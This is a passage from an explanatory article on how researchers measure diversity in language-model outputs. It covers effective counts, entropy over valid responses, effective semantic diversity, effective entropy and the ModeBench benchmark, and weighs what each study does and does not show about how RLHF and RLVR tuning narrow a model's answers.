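- In the colour task, each person saw a word such as "chalk" or "obligation" and chose the closest match from 88 colours. Everyone did this twice for each word, which shows how consistent each person is.
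- In the similarity task, people answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. The concepts were either common animals, which people tend to see alike, or American politicians, which they don't. A clustering model then estimated how many different versions of each concept existed in the population.

Murthy and colleagues simulated individuals by raising the temperature or changing the text before the question, for example by describing a person to imitate. In the colour task, no model came close to the human score of 15.82. Models tuned with RLHF, or with a similar method that uses AI feedback, scored about the same as or lower than their untuned counterparts, except for the Gemma family when the variation came from temperature. In the similarity task, only a few models without this tuning reached the human level.

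The study is good evidence that tuned models make poor stand-ins for a varied population, but weaker evidence about how much of the shortfall comes from tuning, since most of the untuned models also fell short. A higher score isn't always better, either. In the study, putting unrelated, randomly shuffled text before the question increased diversity more than descriptions of people did, and such noise can bring a score closer to the human one without making the simulated individuals resemble real people.

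### Counting only acceptable responses

For tasks with checkable answers, a researcher can distinguish lost mistakes from lost correct alternatives by computing the entropy twice, once over all responses and once over the correct ones. The two entropies can move in opposite directions, for example when a model has two correct methods for a problem and many ways to get it wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
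|---|---|---|
| Correct methods | 0.36 and 0.04 | 0.45 and 0.45 |
| Wrong answers | Twelve at 0.05 each | Two at 0.05 each |
| Entropy over all responses | 2.29 | 1.02 |
| Effective count over all responses | 9.9 | 2.8 |
| Entropy among correct responses | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Effective count among correct responses | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The last two rows rescale the correct methods' probabilities to sum to 1, giving 0.90 and 0.10 before training and 0.50 each afterwards. The overall effective count falls by 72%, yet the model has become more accurate and uses the two correct methods more evenly. A study reporting only the overall count would present this as a severe collapse.

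Counting only correct responses leaves a smaller sample. It also limits the "before" figure to prompts the model could already solve, as in the Olmo 3 study.

Another approach is to count the distinct acceptable responses a user gets from a fixed number of attempts. This count increases with both accuracy and variety, so it can rise even when the acceptable responses become more alike.

### Working programs and good stories

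Shypula and colleagues took this approach with a measure they call effective semantic diversity. For programs, it is the number of different behaviours among valid programs, divided by the number of programs sampled. A program is valid if it runs without errors and returns something on every test input. Programs with matching outputs count as one behaviour.

Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, and 12 of them are valid and all behave differently. Its score is 12/32 = 0.38. After preference training, 24 programs are valid, but nine of them behave identically, so there are 16 different behaviours and the score is 16/32 = 0.50. The score rises even though the chance that two valid programs behave differently falls from 100% to 87%.

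The experiment showed much the same pattern. Shypula and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, both base models and versions tuned with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of the 108 programming tasks described earlier, under three styles of prompt. The researchers compared models only within the same family and reported differences in standard deviations.

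Tuned models scored 1.34 standard deviations higher than base models. Preference-tuned models, which include those trained with DPO or reinforcement learning, scored 0.77 higher than SFT models. The preference-tuned models had more duplicates among their valid programs than the SFT models did, but they scored higher overall because many more of their programs ran.

This doesn't show that RLHF increases useful variety. DPO's gain over SFT was only 0.39 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. Reinforcement learning's gain over SFT was much larger, at 2.49, but Shypula and colleagues avoided pairing the Tülu models with Meta's own preference-tuned models, so that comparison rests on Tülu 3, which went through DPO and then RLVR. Validity is also a weak test of usefulness, because the tasks specify no goal and even a pointless program passes if it runs.

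The paper also defines a pairwise version of the measure. Its printed formula counts a valid program and a broken one as different, so a set of 16 identical valid programs and 16 broken ones would score 0.52. This problem doesn't affect the main results, which use the simple count, or the comparison among valid programs, which contains no broken ones.

For stories, a language-model judge rated quality and similarity on scales from 0 to 1, and the score for a pair was

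quality of the first × quality of the second × (1 − similarity)

Higher quality can outweigh a large loss of variety in the score. Two completely different stories, each of quality 0.5, score 0.25, while two fairly similar stories, each of quality 0.9 and with a similarity of 0.6, score 0.32.

The paper reports large gains from preference tuning over SFT on 100 writing prompts, but its raw scores are hard to reconcile with this. Averaged over the three prompt styles, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 19.4 after SFT, 19.2 after DPO and 18.8 after reinforcement learning. The base model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 9.3, which supports a gain from tuning in general. But tuning doesn't always raise the score, since Meta's own tuned version of the same model scored only 4.0.

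### Effective entropy

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, propose another measure for RLVR. They argue that rewarding a model for high entropy mostly spreads its probability over wrong answers, because wrong answers are so much more numerous. Their "effective entropy" adds up the usual entropy terms but leaves out every invalid response:

effective entropy = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), summed over valid responses only

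Despite its name, this is not the logarithm of an effective count. The valid probabilities add up to V, the chance of a valid response, and not to 1. If we write each p(y) as V × q(y), where q is the distribution among valid responses, the formula becomes

effective entropy = V × H(q) − V ln V

Effective entropy depends on both the share of output that is valid, V, and the variety of that valid output, H(q). Suppose a model gives a valid answer 20% of the time, spread evenly over four methods. Its effective entropy is 0.2 × 1.39 + 0.32 = 0.60. After training, it gives a valid answer 80% of the time, split evenly between only two methods. Its effective entropy rises to 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.18 = 0.73, even though the number of methods has halved.

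The count can also fall when nothing useful is lost. If a question has only one valid answer, a model has an effective entropy of 0.35 when it gives that answer half the time and 0 when it always does.

Fu and colleagues compute the measure over complete texts, where the amount of valid output matters even more. If the valid texts have an entropy of 300 nats, raising accuracy from 50% to 75% increases effective entropy from about 150 to 225 nats without adding any variety. Rewording also counts as variety, because each distinct text is a separate outcome.

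They acknowledge that the measure mixes accuracy with variety, and they tested variety separately. They compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO against one trained with GRPO plus a bonus for effective entropy. They kept the 441 of 500 mathematics problems that each model solved at least eight times in 32 attempts, then drew exactly eight correct solutions per problem from each model. Because the number of correct solutions was equal, higher accuracy alone couldn't raise the count. They removed the final answers and grouped the reasoning by embedding distance.

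| Per problem | GRPO | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Different strategies | 2.31 | 2.68 |
| Effective state count | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| Dominant-mode share | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The gain of 0.37 strategies has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.50, and a second embedding network gave a similar gain of 0.31. Two mathematicians labelled 600 pairs of solutions as using the same strategy or different ones, with a kappa of 0.82, to set and check the grouping threshold. This design is a good example for other studies, but the result compares two forms of RLVR and doesn't show how either changed the starting model. A separate check also found flawed reasoning in about 7% of the solutions with correct answers.

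### ModeBench: when a program can recognize each solution

Each task in ModeBench, which d'Aliberti and colleagues released in October 2026, has several correct solutions. A program checks whether a response is correct and identifies which solution it gives, without using embeddings or judges.

| Task | What the model must do | What counts as a separate solution | Average known solutions per problem |
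|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colour the points of a network so that no linked pair matches | The colours chosen | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Combine given numbers to reach a target | The calculation, ignoring the order of sums and products | 4.5 |
| Python | Write a function that returns a divisor of each of several numbers | The list of divisors | 229 |
| MathIR | Solve an equation by choosing operations from a menu | The sequence of equations along the way | 5.0 |
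| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients that meet nutritional limits | The set of ingredients | 18.2 |

The counts are for the easiest of five levels. Each level has 384 training problems and 128 test problems per task.

d'Aliberti and colleagues mainly measure diversity as the chance that two correct responses give different solutions, estimated from repeated pairs. They convert this chance into an "effective number of modes" of order 2, so their counts aren't comparable with those of Fu and colleagues, which are of order 1.

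Counting the different correct solutions in eight responses would be simpler, but that number rises with accuracy. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time, and its correct responses are split evenly between two solutions. Eight responses then contain 0.67 different correct solutions on average. If the model is always right after training but gives one solution 90% of the time and the other 10%, the average rises to 1.57, while the chance that two correct responses differ falls from 0.50 to 0.18.

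d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of the five tasks with three RLVR algorithms, repeating each run five times. Diversity among correct responses fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and algorithm. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, the figure was as low as 22.

Here too, the before-and-after averages can cover different problems. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore drew 64 new responses per problem for graph colouring and PantryPlan, and used only problems that qualified in both conditions. On these problems, Dr. GRPO reduced diversity in all 30 training runs, across three models. The change in problems is therefore unlikely to explain the result, at least for those two tasks.

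A model can become more accurate without losing these solutions. In another set of runs, the model kept training equally on one stored example of each correct solution it had found. For Qwen2.5-3B, adding this to MaxRL raised diversity by an average of 0.09 and the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 15 percentage points. It required extra computation but no extra sampled responses.

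They also tested whether the alternatives were useful. After drawing four correct responses to a problem, they withdrew an option, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked whether any of the four still worked. Adding stored examples to Dr. GRPO raised the survival rate by 20 percentage points in graph colouring and by 8 to 10 points in Countdown, Python and PantryPlan, but by only 0.1 points in MathIR. The stored examples may have improved the model in other ways too, so diversity may not account for the whole gain.

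### Accurate and repetitive

ModeBench also covers seven hosted models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On Levels 1 to 3, they averaged 0.991 for correctness, which seems to be the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts. Their diversity averaged 0.232. The most diverse model with fewer than 2 billion parameters had a diversity score of 0.570 but answered only 27.3% of its problems correctly.

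Under stricter grading of the answer format, the effective number of modes ranged from 1.17 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.47 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Taking more samples didn't turn up many more solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol answered each of 32 Level 3 Python problems 512 times and found an average of 1.34 different solutions, out of about 355.

This repetition isn't clearly a defect. The prompts asked for one valid answer, and a solver that tries colours in a fixed order would also return the same colouring every time. Some of the concentration came from the prompts. When d'Aliberti and colleagues removed a hint about the order of operations from MathIR, GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 0.9 more distinct solutions per eight correct responses.

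ModeBench's training experiments test RLVR, and the finished hosted models have no base models to compare them with. ModeBench therefore provides strong evidence that RLVR can narrow the range of correct answers a model gives and that accurate models can be very repetitive, but it doesn't isolate any effect of RLHF.

### Choosing a reference

Judging whether a count is too low requires a reference count, which should depend on what users will do with the responses.

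| Use | Reference | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from a known list | Uniform distribution | Effective count with the number of options |
| Simulated survey or experiment | People's answers to the same question | The share of each answer |
| Measuring the effect of a training stage | The model just before that stage | Counts over all responses and over valid ones |
| Offering alternatives or making repeated attempts | All valid solutions | The share of valid responses, and the effective count among them |
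| A factual question asked once | None | Accuracy only |

Comparing a tuned model with its base model shows what training as a whole changed, but not how the model ought to behave. Suppose 90% of people answer yes to a survey question, while a base model answers yes 50% of the time and its tuned version 88% of the time. Tuning lowers the effective count from 2.0 to 1.4, but it also brings the model closer to the human answers, reducing the distance from 0.40 to 0.02. Matching the human count isn't enough to show that a model answers as people do, because a model that answered no 90% of the time would have the same count.

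Nobody can list all the valid responses for stories and other creative work, but a researcher can pool acceptable responses from people and several models, then measure how much of that pool each model covers. Different models often give different answers, so the pool should be broader than any one model's output. In ModeBench, d'Aliberti and colleagues combined four responses from one hosted model with four from another. For all 21 pairs of models, the combined set contained more distinct correct solutions than eight responses from a single model did, averaged over the two models in the pair.
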